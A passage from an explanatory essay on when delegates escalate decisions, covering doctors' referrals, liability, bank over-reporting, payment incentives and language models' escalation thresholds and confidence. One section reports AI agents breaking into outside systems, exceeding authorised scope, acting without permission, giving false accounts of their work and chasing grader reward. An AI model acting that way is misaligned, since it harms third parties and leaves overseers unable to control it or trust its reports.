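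A small sample can explain Holtgrave and colleagues' result but not the others. Among the 146 Israeli doctors, a correlation needed to be only about 0.16 to reach statistical significance, but none of the five traits correlated significantly with average use of services. The highest correlation for the traits considered here was 0.15, for stress.

Two studies count against another possible explanation, that general traits don't carry over to clinical decisions. For example, a doctor who climbs mountains may be very careful with patients. If this were the problem, a medical scale should predict clinical decisions better than a general one. But Pearson and colleagues found that the general risk scale predicted admissions and the medical stress scale did not, and Fiscella and Franks found the same pattern for spending.

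The type of decision may matter more, because temperament can affect only borderline cases. Chest pain in an emergency department produces many such cases, while a family doctor's total referral rate includes many patients whose need is clear. A large effect on the borderline cases would then look small in the total rate.

The Israeli results give this idea little support, since risk-taking explained none of the variation in emergency visits for chest pain. But a typical doctor's patients made only about four such visits a year, and may have made some of them without seeing the doctor first. A better test would be to give the risk scale to GPs who all judge the same borderline patients, as the GPs in Kostopoulou and colleagues' lung cancer study did.

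On present evidence, temperament probably has a small effect on how often family doctors refer patients, and perhaps a larger one on a few frightening decisions, such as those about chest pain. Temperament is unlikely to be a main reason some doctors refer twice as often as others.

### Language models' thresholds and confidence

Researchers can measure a language model's escalation threshold more directly than a doctor's, because they can give the model the same decision hundreds of times and change one detail. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did this with eight models. The models made predictions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films, then chose whether to act on each prediction or escalate it to a human.

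The researchers told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates. A model's threshold is the accuracy at which its line crosses 50%. The last column of the table gives the cost ratio at which that threshold would be right.

| Model | Escalation threshold | How many times as bad as asking an error would have to be |
|---|---|---|
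| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No ratio is high enough |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No ratio is high enough |

A threshold above 100% means that the fitted escalation rate stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy. It should not be taken literally, because some models' escalation rates rose and fell irregularly and a straight line fits them badly. Still, the differences between models are too large to dismiss, and they follow no obvious pattern. The larger Qwen model has a higher threshold than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model has a lower threshold than the smaller one.

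Confidence did not explain the differences either. Mixtral 8x7B escalated as if it expected to be right 97% of the time when it had no information about accuracy, yet it has one of the highest thresholds. GPT-5-mini has the lowest threshold, although its implied estimate was only 80%. A firm that replaced Mixtral 8x7B with GPT-5-mini would therefore get an agent that was less confident but escalated less often.

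Within a single model, confidence does affect caution. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option of declining to answer. The models mostly declined the questions on which they had been least confident. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also altered the internal activity that represents confidence. The model declined less often when they raised it and more often when they lowered it.

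These models seem to lack a way to adjust their caution to how serious an error would be. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a right answer and none for declining, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure, and at 100 only if it is 99% sure. The models almost never declined, whatever the penalty.

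On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, only 26% of GPT-5-mini's decisions matched the choice implied by its stated confidence. When the researchers applied the decision rule for the model, using its stated confidence, its average loss fell by more than four fifths.

The two sets of results are compatible. In another part of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a given level, and the models adjusted how often they declined. The models Wang and colleagues tested had to work out the level from the penalty, but apparently didn't.

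DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's results suggest that reasoning helps with this step. They told models that an error was four times as bad as escalating. With this information, Qwen3.5-9B's share of right decisions rose only from 62% to 64%, but it reached 79% when the model could also reason at length. GPT-5-mini's share rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% with more reasoning.

A model's stated confidence is an imperfect guide to how likely it is to be right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models rated their confidence in an answer and then chose whether to commit to it. The ratings matched that choice more closely than they matched the answer's correctness. Kumaran and colleagues likewise found that stated confidence helped to predict when a model would decline to answer, but was worse than the model's internal probabilities at separating right answers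 from wrong ones. Stated confidence may therefore partly reflect a model's willingness to act.

### Is a cautious model risk-averse?

Some researchers describe models' caution as a personality trait. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models fly a simulated drone, assess emergency patients and invest money. At each decision, a model rated the danger and then chose how boldly to act. Five of the models ranked in the same order, from most to least cautious, in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone but the most cautious in the other two tasks.

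This is good evidence that some models have stable tendencies, but it doesn't show that those tendencies are risk aversion. A model that habitually gives high danger ratings will look bold, because it appears to take the same action despite more danger. The models' estimates of how much harm a crash or a missed diagnosis would do may also have differed.

Choices between gambles can help identify risk aversion. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. A risk-neutral model switches to the sure option at about 9.5 tokens, rather than at the gamble's average payoff of 10, because the offers rise in whole tokens. A risk-averse model switches at a lower amount. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 switched at 7.6 tokens and its GPT-5.6 at 9.5.

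Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are closer to risk-neutral because they calculate each option's average payoff and choose the option with the higher one. Older models were also closer to risk-neutral when they could reason before answering.

Llama 4 Maverick took part in three of these experiments, and its results are hard to reconcile with a single attitude to risk. It was risk-neutral or slightly risk-seeking in Mikaelson and colleagues' gambles. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that it usually escalated unless a prediction was at least 92% likely to be right. Yet it was one of the models that almost never declined a question in Wang and colleagues' experiment, even when the penalty for an error was ten points or more. The prompts and tasks differed, but general risk aversion should have shown up in all three experiments.

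A simpler explanation is that the model has learned to answer exam questions but to treat an offer to hand a decision to a human as a hint that handing it over might be wise. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did not tell the models the costs in their main experiment, so the models had to assume their own. GPT-5-mini improved a lot when it knew the costs and could reason about them, which suggests that much of its error came from missing information and not from a fixed attitude to risk.

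The word "risk-averse" also suggests that the decision maker has something to lose. A doctor who misses a heart attack may lose sleep or face a lawsuit, but nothing comparable happened to the models in these experiments. Mikaelson and colleagues tried to create a stake by telling models that their tokens would determine, for example, how much computing power they received. Most models became more cautious in at least one such condition, but GPT-5.6 did not change, and nobody knows whether any of the models treated the consequences as real. Saying that a model has a high escalation threshold is safer because it describes the model's behavior without assuming a reason for it.

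Of the models, Claude Opus 5 most resembles a risk-averse person. When acting as a pension fund manager, it chose a certain return of 6% a year over an even chance of 12% or 2%. It noted that the gamble had the higher average, but argued that a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them. If this was its real reason, it was weighing the harm of each outcome rather than simply avoiding variable returns. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, was even more cautious and often refused to choose.

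Opus 5 was also more cautious on behalf of people than for itself. In the token game, it switched to the sure option at 8.0 when the tokens were for a human and at 9.1 when they were for the model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 switched at 7.8 for a human and 9.6 for itself, while GPT-5.6 switched at 9.5 in both cases. Most people dislike risk, so a model that chooses on their behalf may serve them better by being cautious than by maximising the average payoff.

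## Liability and blame

Unlike temperament, which varies between doctors, the law can change the consequences of an error for every doctor at once. *Liability* is legal responsibility for harm. Patients can sue a doctor who misses a cancer, but they rarely sue over an unnecessary referral. Doctors therefore bear liability mostly for referring too little, which should push them to refer more. Doctors who change their care mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits practise *defensive medicine*.

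### How liability moves the threshold

Suppose again that a referral costs 1 and a missed illness 4, and that the doctor cares about both as much as the patient does, so the threshold is 75%. Now suppose one in ten missed illnesses leads to a lawsuit that costs the doctor 60. Each missed illness then costs the doctor another 6 on average, or 10 in total, and the doctor's threshold rises to 90%.

This is a bias only if the doctor's threshold was already right. Suppose a doctor bears the full burden of arranging a referral, which is 1, but feels only half of the patient's loss from a missed illness, which is 2 instead of 4. This doctor's threshold is 50%. Liability that adds 2 to each missed illness would raise it to 75%, which is what the patient needs. To show that liability causes over-escalation, researchers must show both that doctors do more when patients can sue and that patients gain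 too little from the extra care.

A referral may also move responsibility to the specialist. If the specialist is right nine times in ten, the best threshold for the patient is 65% rather than 75%, because the patient still suffers from the specialist's mistakes. A doctor who won't be blamed for those mistakes can ignore them and keep using 75%, and will then refer too often even if lawsuits over missed illnesses cost no more than they should.

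Liability can also have the opposite effect when the safer-looking option is dangerous. Suppose a surgeon could reasonably either operate on a patient or not. If one in 500 such patients sues after an operation and one in 1,000 sues after not having one, a surgeon who wants to avoid lawsuits will operate less. A family doctor who refers the patient has less reason to fear being sued over the operation, because someone else will perform it.

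### Soldiers who cannot sue

Most studies of defensive medicine compare places or periods whose laws differ slightly, such as in whether they cap damages, and doctors may not notice the difference. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) examines patients who could not sue at all. Under American law, active-duty members of the armed forces had no right to sue over negligent care in a military hospital. Their families and military retirees could sue, as could active-duty patients treated in civilian hospitals.

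*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, says that Frakes and Gruber used data on nearly 12 million people whom the Military Health System served between 2003 and 2013. They looked at hospital inpatients, whose care carries more legal risk than outpatient care and whose outcomes are easier to observe.

Military and civilian hospitals differ in many ways besides liability, so the researchers used families and retirees, who can sue in both, to remove those other differences. Suppose that care in military hospitals is 15% less intensive than in civilian ones for soldiers, and 10% less intensive for families and retirees. The 10% presumably reflects the other differences between the hospitals, and the remaining 5 points are the estimated effect of immunity.

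Patients' choices could still distort this comparison, for example if soldiers with complicated illnesses tended to go to civilian hospitals. But the military closed several base hospitals during the period, which moved many soldiers to hospitals where they could sue, for reasons unrelated to how ill they were. Immunity reduced inpatient care by about 5% under both approaches. Most of the effect was in diagnosis, where patients who could not sue had 22% less testing.

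Frakes and Gruber found no sign that immunity led to more deaths or returns to hospital. This suggests that much of the extra care did little for patients, although they did not consider these results conclusive. Soldiers are healthier than most people, so even a harmful reduction in testing might cause too few deaths to detect.

The 5% could also be too low or too high. Doctors in military hospitals treated both soldiers and their families, and if they followed the same routine for everyone, the comparison would understate the effect of lawsuits. It would overstate the effect if military hospitals gave soldiers less care for some other reason, such as pressure to return them to duty. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence suggestive. They also warn that military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be salaried. A doctor who earns a fee for each test might respond differently to the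 threat of a lawsuit.

### Liability and caesareans

Immunity had the opposite effect in a companion study of childbirth, *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (Frakes and Gruber, 2020). The study used the same method and also compared births by the same mother, which removes lasting differences between mothers. When mothers could not sue, the caesarean rate was 4% higher. This is a small change, such as a rise from 25 to 26 caesareans per 100 births.

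Obstetricians have good reason to fear lawsuits. Frakes and Gruber cite a projection that 74% of obstetricians and gynaecologists would face a malpractice claim by the age of 45, compared with 55% of doctors in internal medicine and its subspecialties. This fear could lead obstetricians to perform fewer caesareans, rather than more as many people assume, because a caesarean is major surgery and a patient can sue if it goes wrong. Gruber explains in *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?*, a report on the research in the trade magazine MD+DI, that doctors who worry about "errors of commission" may treat patients less.

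Frakes and Gruber call too much care *positive defensive medicine* and too little care *negative defensive medicine*. They found no evidence that immunity changed the health of mothers or babies, but some of these estimates were imprecise. The fall in caesareans when mothers can sue may therefore have been harmless, harmful or helpful.

Together, the two studies suggest that liability pushes doctors towards whichever option leaves them less exposed to it. When a patient's condition worries a family doctor, that option is usually referral. A coding agent's developer is usually less exposed if the agent asks before taking a dangerous action, because asking can't itself delete data.

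### Why most doctors say they practise defensively

In surveys, most doctors say that they practise defensive medicine. This can be consistent with the 5% effect that Frakes and Gruber found, because they measured how much care changed, while the surveys count doctors who ever act defensively. A doctor who orders one unnecessary scan a month would be counted. When Forrest and colleagues asked family doctors about individual referrals, the doctors cited medicolegal concerns in only 2.9% of them.

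Doctors may also overestimate the role of lawsuits. A doctor who orders a scan for fear of missing something might describe that fear as legal, even if they would have ordered the scan without any risk of a lawsuit. The researchers have described the size of the effect in different ways. According to NBER, they concluded that fear of litigation is "a key determinant" of American treatment patterns. But *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the same research, reports that defensive medicine, though real, has a limited effect on spending.

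The military study measured inpatient spending on patients who were already in hospital, so it can't show whether immunity would have changed a family doctor's decision to send them there. Diagnostic testing is a closer comparison to referral, because doctors order tests, and make many referrals, to find out something before deciding. If immunity reduced referrals by the same 22%, a doctor who now refers 100 patients would refer 78. That reduction would matter to a health system, but it is much smaller than the difference among Norway's out-of-hours doctors, where the highest-referring quarter referred 2.3 times as often as the lowest.

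Liability is a poor explanation for why some doctors refer more than their colleagues, since doctors in the same country mostly work under the same law. It can raise everyone's referral rate, but it would explain the differences only if some doctors feared lawsuits more than others, and Shashar and colleagues found little sign that such fear affects care.

### Banks that report too much

Banks face a more extreme version of the same incentive. American banks must report any transactions they find suspicious to the government, which uses the reports to decide which transactions to investigate for money laundering. The bank is the delegate, and each report is an escalation. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, notes that the government fines banks for failing to report, but not for reporting a legal transaction. It fined Riggs Bank $25 million, Arab Bank $24 million and AmSouth Bank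 $50 million.

In Takáts's model, a bank examines a transfer, gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering, and then decides whether to file a report. The government can see whether the bank filed one but not how suspicious the bank was, because a short report can't convey everything the bank knows about a customer.

Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 transfers are money laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The signal will flag 90 of the illegal transfers and 990 of the legal ones. If the bank reports only the flagged transfers, one report in 12 will concern money laundering.

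Suppose a report costs the bank $100, and half of all unreported laundering later comes to light and leads to a fine. A flagged transfer has an 8.3% chance of being money laundering, so reporting it is worthwhile for the bank if the fine is more than $2,400. An unflagged transfer has only about a 0.1% chance, so reporting it is worthwhile only if the fine is more than about $178,000. Above that, reporting every transfer is cheaper for the bank.

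The government then receives 10,000 reports instead of 1,080. Only one in 100 concerns money laundering, the same share as among all transfers, so the reports contain no information. Investigators with time for 500 cases would find about 42 cases of laundering among the 1,080 reports, but only about five among the 10,000. Takáts calls this excessive reporting "crying wolf".

Here, each additional report makes all the others less useful. The simple threshold model leaves out this effect because it assumes that each unnecessary referral does a fixed amount of harm. Requests for approval could similarly become less useful if a user gets so many that they stop reading them.

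Takáts recommends lowering fines but not abolishing them, since banks need some reason to look for suspicious transfers. Another remedy is to charge banks a fee for each report, which discourages false alarms. In the example, a $100 fee would double the cost of reporting, so the bank would not report everything until the fine reached about $357,000.

The model also implies that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. The pressure on a bank to report depends on both the size of the fine and the chance that the government discovers what the bank failed to report. If laundering becomes more harmful, the government has reason to investigate more, so the same fine puts more pressure on the bank. The government should then reduce the fine to avoid a flood of reports. Takáts therefore argues that the higher fines after the Patriot Act, the American anti-terrorism law of 2001,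 may have been a mistake.

American data from before 2006 fit the theory. Over about ten years, fines rose and banks filed more reports, yet prosecutions for money laundering fell, while estimates of the amount laundered stayed about the same. Regulators also complained of "defensive filing". But many other things changed during those years, and prosecutions might have fallen for reasons unrelated to the quality of reports, such as a shift of investigators to other crimes. The estimates of the amount laundered are also imprecise.

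A study of Italian banks found a different result. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reporting before and after the authorities inspected them, using other banks to account for changes that affected all banks. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened. The extra reports were not all low quality, contrary to what the crying-wolf theory might suggest.

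Both findings could be right. In Takáts's model, pressure improves reporting until the bank reports every transfer that looks suspicious, and does harm only beyond that point. Italian banks may have been reporting too little before the inspections. An inspection can also teach a bank what to look for, which a fine for one missed transfer may not do. According to *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), concern about useless reports has led both the United States and Europe to replace fixed rules with a risk-based approach.

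The banks show most clearly what happens when the penalty for failing to report is high and a false alarm has almost no consequences for the bank. But a bank reports on its customers to a government that may fine the bank, whereas a doctor who refers a patient is usually trying to help the patient. A doctor who referred everyone would also anger patients and colleagues, so medicine is unlikely to reach the extreme case in the model.

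### Why blame could push AI developers either way

Nobody can sue or fine an AI model. Liability and blame fall on people and companies, so they only indirectly affect when an agent asks for input. A developer, for example, can respond by training the model differently, changing its harness or deciding not to release it.

A developer has some of the same incentives as a doctor. An agent that breaks into another company's computers makes the news, while one that asks needless questions only annoys its user. Governments are also adding legal penalties. In August 2026 the European Union gained powers to fine model providers and restrict their access to its market, according to a news article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Regulators seem much more likely to use these powers when an agent does something harmful than when it asks too many questions.

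But customers also judge developers on finished work, and an agent that keeps stopping to ask finishes less of it. This gives developers a reason to make agents ask less often. Doctors face less of this pressure because patients don't usually choose a doctor for referring as little as possible. Blame alone therefore doesn't predict whether agents will ask too much or too little.

Blame could also make agents ask about the wrong things. Choosing the wrong database for a small firm may waste a month's work, but it won't make the news. A developer that responded mainly to publicity would want its agents to ask before deleting files or contacting outside systems, and would care less whether they asked about an unclear specification. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents often asked for confirmation before acting but seldom asked about missing information, which fits this pattern. These results don't show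 that blame was the cause, because a missing detail is also harder to notice than a risky action.

### OpenAI's response to its agents' break-ins

A public incident can affect what a developer tests and releases, as OpenAI's recent models show. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents gained access to Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later suspended the training that lets its most capable models use tools.

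The company also built a test in response to the Hugging Face incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September, reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards used in the released product, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

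OpenAI describes the link from the incident to the test, but the link from the test to the model's behaviour is an inference. The two models differ in many ways, so the improvement might not have come from training aimed at this problem. A perfect score also doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra asks when it should, because a model can stay within its limits by giving up instead of asking for permission.

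The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. OpenAI had built it to handle more demanding tasks with less human help and planned to release it in October 2026. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision to Reuters.

One problem with the model OpenAI cancelled was that it failed to ask. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), a fuller summary of the Journal's report, states that the model continued tasks without requesting permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it went beyond what users had asked for without checking back. It was also more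 deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done. This makes the failure to ask worse, since a user who gets a false account can't object to an action that the agent should have asked about.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on "laziness" but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". Training the model to finish more work may have made it less willing to stop and ask, but Jain did not say that one result caused the other.

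OpenAI's decision to cancel the release shows that a developer may give up a planned launch partly because a model asks too little. Cancelling a release also changes the behaviour users encounter, without changing the model. But the decision doesn't show how much outside blame mattered. OpenAI made it after several embarrassing incidents, and in the same month its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined a call to slow AI development. The company also had good reasons of its own to withhold a model that misreported its work.

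The cancellation did not settle the problem. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found that it often did more than the user intended. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the model as very good at pursuing what an AI grader would reward. This suggests that penalties and rewards in training may matter more than blame from outside. However, the description is one critic's judgement and does not measure how often the model asks.

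A developer can also respond to blame without making its models ask more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists monitoring, safeguards that block actions, and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. Such limits reduce the harm an error can do but not the burden of answering a question. This lowers the right threshold for acting without asking, so an agent in a sandbox should ask less often than one outside it.

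## What it costs the decision maker to ask

Fear of lawsuits raises the cost a doctor assigns to being wrong, but the escalation threshold depends just as much on the cost of asking, which may include a lost fee or an awkward phone call. In the running example, where asking costs 1 and an error costs 4, halving the cost of asking raises the doctor's threshold from 75% to 87.5%. The private cost of asking can also be negative. A doctor who earns the same whether or not they treat a patient may save half an hour by referring, and would then benefit from referring even a patient they were certain to treat correctly.

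### Fees and fixed payments

Under *fee for service*, a doctor earns money for each consultation or procedure. Under *capitation*, the doctor receives a fixed sum for each registered patient, however much care that patient needs. Suppose removing a mole takes half an hour and the fee is $60. Referring the patient saves either doctor half an hour, but only the fee-for-service doctor loses $60 by doing so, so capitation should lead to more referrals.

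In 2006 Ontario introduced a form of capitation that paid participating doctors a base amount for each patient, adjusted for age and sex, plus some extra payments for services such as diabetes management. In *Family physician remuneration schemes and specialist referrals*, Sarma, Mehta and colleagues (2018) used records from 2005 to 2013 to compare family doctors who switched to this scheme from one based more on fees with those who did not switch. They gave more weight to non-switchers who resembled the switchers, and allowed for lasting differences between individual doctors. Switching raised a doctor's yearly referrals to specialists by about 5% to 7%, and the cost of those referrals by 7% to 9%.

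The doctors chose whether to switch, so some of the increase may have another cause. For example, a doctor who wanted to do fewer minor procedures had a reason both to choose capitation and to refer more. The result also depends on how soon after the change a study was done. Sisira Sarma told Western University (2018) that early evidence had shown a reduction in referrals, which did not last. Data from 2019 are consistent with the later increase. *Association between primary care physicians’ practice models and referral rates to specialists* found that Ontario's Family Health Teams, capitated practices with a wider team of staff, referred more than fee-for-service practices and about as much as capitated practices without such teams.

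Studies elsewhere suggest the same effect. *Effect of capitation payment method on health outcomes, healthcare utilization, and referrals* estimated that capitation in Ghana made malaria outpatients about 14 percentage points more likely to be referred to higher-level care. *Physician payment methods*, a review, describes a Norwegian study in which doctors who moved from fees to capitation sent more patients to private clinics for services they could have provided themselves. Those referrals look like over-escalation, although a few of the patients may have received better care at the clinic.

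### Budgets that GPs spend

A health system can also make a referral expensive for the doctor. From 1991 to 1999, larger English practices could volunteer for *fundholding*, which gave them a yearly budget for certain non-emergency operations. Dusheiko, Gravelle and colleagues (2003), in *The Effects of Budgets on Doctors Behaviour*, explain that a practice could not pay any surplus directly to its partners, but could spend it on patient services or building improvements. The partners might then profit when they sold the building.

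If an operation cost £1,000, a fundholding practice that avoided it had £1,000 more to spend. For other practices, the local health authority held a single budget covering about 100 practices. If they shared the saving equally, the practice that avoided the operation gained £10. Once a fundholder ran out of money, the health authority often covered the overspending, and another operation then cost the practice almost nothing.

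The scheme also rewarded practices for sending more patients to hospital before joining, because the health authority based each budget on past admissions. Dusheiko and colleagues cite a study of 58 practices, which found that practices increased their admissions in the year before they became fundholders and reduced them in the first year afterwards. A simple comparison of those two years would therefore exaggerate how much fundholding reduced admissions.

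Comparing fundholders with other practices is misleading too, because the practices that volunteered were already different. *The effect of financial incentives on gatekeeping doctors* (2006) avoids much of this problem by studying the end of the scheme, when every fundholder had to leave it. It compares how admissions changed in more than 7,000 practices over the two years before and the two years after. In this published version, abolition raised former fundholders' admissions for the operations their budgets had covered by 3.5% to 5.1%, and by about 8% among practices that had joined early. In the working paper, the budgets accounted for 57% of the difference in non-emergency admissions between fundholders and other practices, and the kind of practice that volunteered accounted for the other 43%.

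These figures are for hospital admissions, which happen only after a specialist has seen the referred patient. If fundholders mostly chose not to refer patients whom the specialist would have sent home without an operation, their referrals fell by more than their admissions did. The results also don't show whether too few of the fundholders' patients had operations or too many of the other practices' patients did.

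England tried budgets again with the Health and Social Care Act of 2012, which gave groups led by GPs control of about two thirds of the NHS budget. Lopez Bernal, Lu and colleagues (2017) found in *Association between the 2012 Health and Social Care Act and specialist visits* that referrals rose, though many experts had expected them to fall. Before the reform, GPs' referrals led to a steady 48.3 first visits to specialists per 1,000 people each quarter. By the end of 2015 the figure was 57.6, which was 19.1% above the earlier trend. In Scotland, where the Act did not apply, the rate hardly changed.

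The example of the £1,000 operation suggests why referrals did not fall. Each group held one budget for all the practices in its area, so a GP who avoided a referral saved their own practice very little. Some groups offered practices £6,000 to £11,000 for reducing referrals, but this was not part of the national scheme. The shared budget doesn't explain why referrals rose, but Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest that the new administrative work may have left GPs with less time for patients, which would make referral more attractive. Another change that affected only England could also be responsible.

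Where payment does affect how often doctors refer, the effect is usually modest. The Ontario and fundholding estimates are between 3% and 8%, while some doctors refer twice as often as others paid under the same rules.

### Shorter waits for a cancer diagnosis

For a patient with suspected cancer, much of the burden of referral is the wait for an answer. In 2017, five of England's 152 acute hospital trusts, the bodies that run NHS hospitals, began piloting a target to diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days of an urgent referral. Hayes, Meacock and colleagues (2023), in *How do family doctors respond to reduced waiting times for cancer diagnosis*, studied how GPs reacted.

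They expected GPs to refer patients with obvious signs of cancer whatever the wait, but thought the pilot could raise or lower referrals of borderline patients. A GP might refer more of them because the hospital could rule out cancer quickly, or might spend longer looking for another explanation, knowing that the hospital would act fast if the GP found none.

With the published data, the researchers could study only bowel cancer, which three of the trusts had included in the pilot, and lung cancer, which two had. The NHS did not yet publish performance against the 28-day target, so they instead measured the share of patients who waited more than two weeks for a first appointment. For bowel cancer, this share fell by 3.91 percentage points at the pilot hospitals relative to other hospitals. Urgent referrals for suspected bowel cancer rose by 10.8% at practices that had sent all their suspected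 cancer patients to the pilot hospitals, compared with practices that had sent none there.

For lung cancer, the pilot did not shorten waits, and referrals fell by 10.5%. The share of late appointments rose by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, though this could be chance. If waits did grow longer, the lung and bowel results both suggest that GPs refer less when patients must wait longer. Otherwise, something else reduced lung referrals by a tenth, and something other than shorter waits might also have raised bowel referrals by a tenth. The study included too few hospitals to tell which explanation is right. The increase in bowel referrals was also not statistically significant when Hayes and colleagues looked only at the first year.

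If GPs did respond to the wait, they may have been right to. The patient does the waiting, so a shorter wait lowers the principal's cost of a referral and raises the right threshold. But each additional referral lengthens the queue for other patients. Hayes and colleagues cite a study of ordinary hospital appointments in which shorter waits led to so many new referrals that the waits eventually returned to their original length.

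### A paediatrician in the practice

Another way to make asking easier is to bring the specialist to the GP. Hiscock, Moore and colleagues tested this in 22 practices in Melbourne and Sydney (*Strengthening Care for Children (SC4C), an Integrated Paediatrician–General Practitioner Model*, 2025). A paediatrician joined each practice for half a day a week for six months, then once a fortnight for another six. GPs and paediatricians saw children together, with the GP in charge, and discussed cases once a month. GPs could also phone or email a paediatrician on weekdays.

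Practices began the programme at different times, in random order, so the researchers could compare practices that had the support with those still waiting for it. GPs referred children to a public hospital in 2.3% of consultations without the support and 1.9% with it. In the main analysis, the fall was 0.34 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant. After adjustment for how the practice charged patients and for the GP's sex, it was 0.37 points (95% confidence interval: 0.03 to 0.70).

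The whole reduction came from GPs who had referred at least 5% of children before the support began. Their rate fell from 7.3% to 3.0%, while the rate for other GPs hardly changed (1.7% to 1.8%). But there were only 17 high referrers, with about 200 earlier consultations each. Some had probably reached 5% because they happened to see several very ill children, and their rates would have fallen without the support. The high referrers' rates stayed low after the paediatricians left, but rates that had been high by chance would also have stayed low.

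Referrals to private paediatricians fell by more, from 4.0% of consultations to 2.8%. This result covers all the GPs, so it does not have the same problem. After the support ended, private referrals rose by 0.42 percentage points but remained 0.94 points below their original level. About a third of the fall was therefore reversed, as one would expect if GPs had been asking the supporting paediatricians for informal advice instead of referring children. The rest lasted, which suggests that the GPs had learned to manage more children themselves.

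The advice was easy for the GPs to get, but it took a lot of the paediatricians' time. Hospital and private referrals together fell by roughly 1,500 over the 96,804 consultations with support. To achieve this, the paediatricians took part in 1,984 joint consultations, more than half of which lasted 20 to 40 minutes. They may have spent as much time on these children as they would have in clinics. But the families avoided a separate appointment and often a long wait, and the GPs could watch a specialist at work.

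### What it costs to look unsure

Hiscock and colleagues recorded only 154 phone calls and emails, about one per GP in a year. The visits may have left GPs with little need to phone, but an awkward question is also easier to ask someone already in the room than someone the GP has to interrupt.

Interrupting someone senior is likely to be harder still. Suppose a nurse notices at three in the morning that a patient is breathing faster than an hour ago. Phoning the doctor on call takes two minutes, but if the patient turns out to be fine, the nurse has woken a senior colleague for nothing and may seem less competent. If the nurse instead waits for another set of readings and the patient is deteriorating, the patient bears most of the harm.

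The nurse's worry may be well founded even if the doctor is reasonable. A less skilled delegate should ask more often, just as Dr Bell should refer more patients than Dr Ames. So if one nurse phones much more than the others, the doctor has some grounds to think that nurse is less skilled, even if every call was right. The same applies to a junior doctor whose consultant will later write a reference. Both the nurse and the junior doctor therefore have a private reason to ask too little, which may be strongest for those who are least confident.

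Hospitals can weaken this link with a rule that staff must call when a patient's pulse or breathing passes a set limit. The call then shows only that the nurse followed the rule. However, late calls alone do not prove that staff were afraid to ask. A nurse who did not call may have missed the change or judged it harmless, and the rule would help in those cases too. To measure the effect of standing, researchers would have to compare how often the same staff, when caring for equally ill patients, call seniors who welcome questions and seniors who do not.

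### Instructions and tools for coding agents

An AI agent doesn't lose a fee by asking or need to impress a consultant. How readily it asks depends partly on its training, which a later section covers, and partly on its instructions and tools, which can make asking easy or almost rule it out.

In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh and colleagues tested this with commercial coding agents on tasks from HiL-Bench, whose instructions contain deliberate gaps. With their ordinary settings, OpenAI's Codex passed 7% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Code passed 3%. Both had a tool for asking the user questions but seldom used it. One reason was that some harnesses strongly discouraged or prevented questions once the agent moved from planning to writing code, which is often when the gaps in these tasks become apparent.

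The researchers then added detailed guidance on when and how to ask, together with a question tool of their own. The best version differed between the agents, and raised the pass rate to 53% for Codex but only 15% for Claude Code. Telling Codex that it must ask, and would fail the task if it did not, raised its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7, about what a task with three to five gaps requires. Similar instructions added an average of only 0.9 questions for Claude Code, which then passed 12% of tasks.

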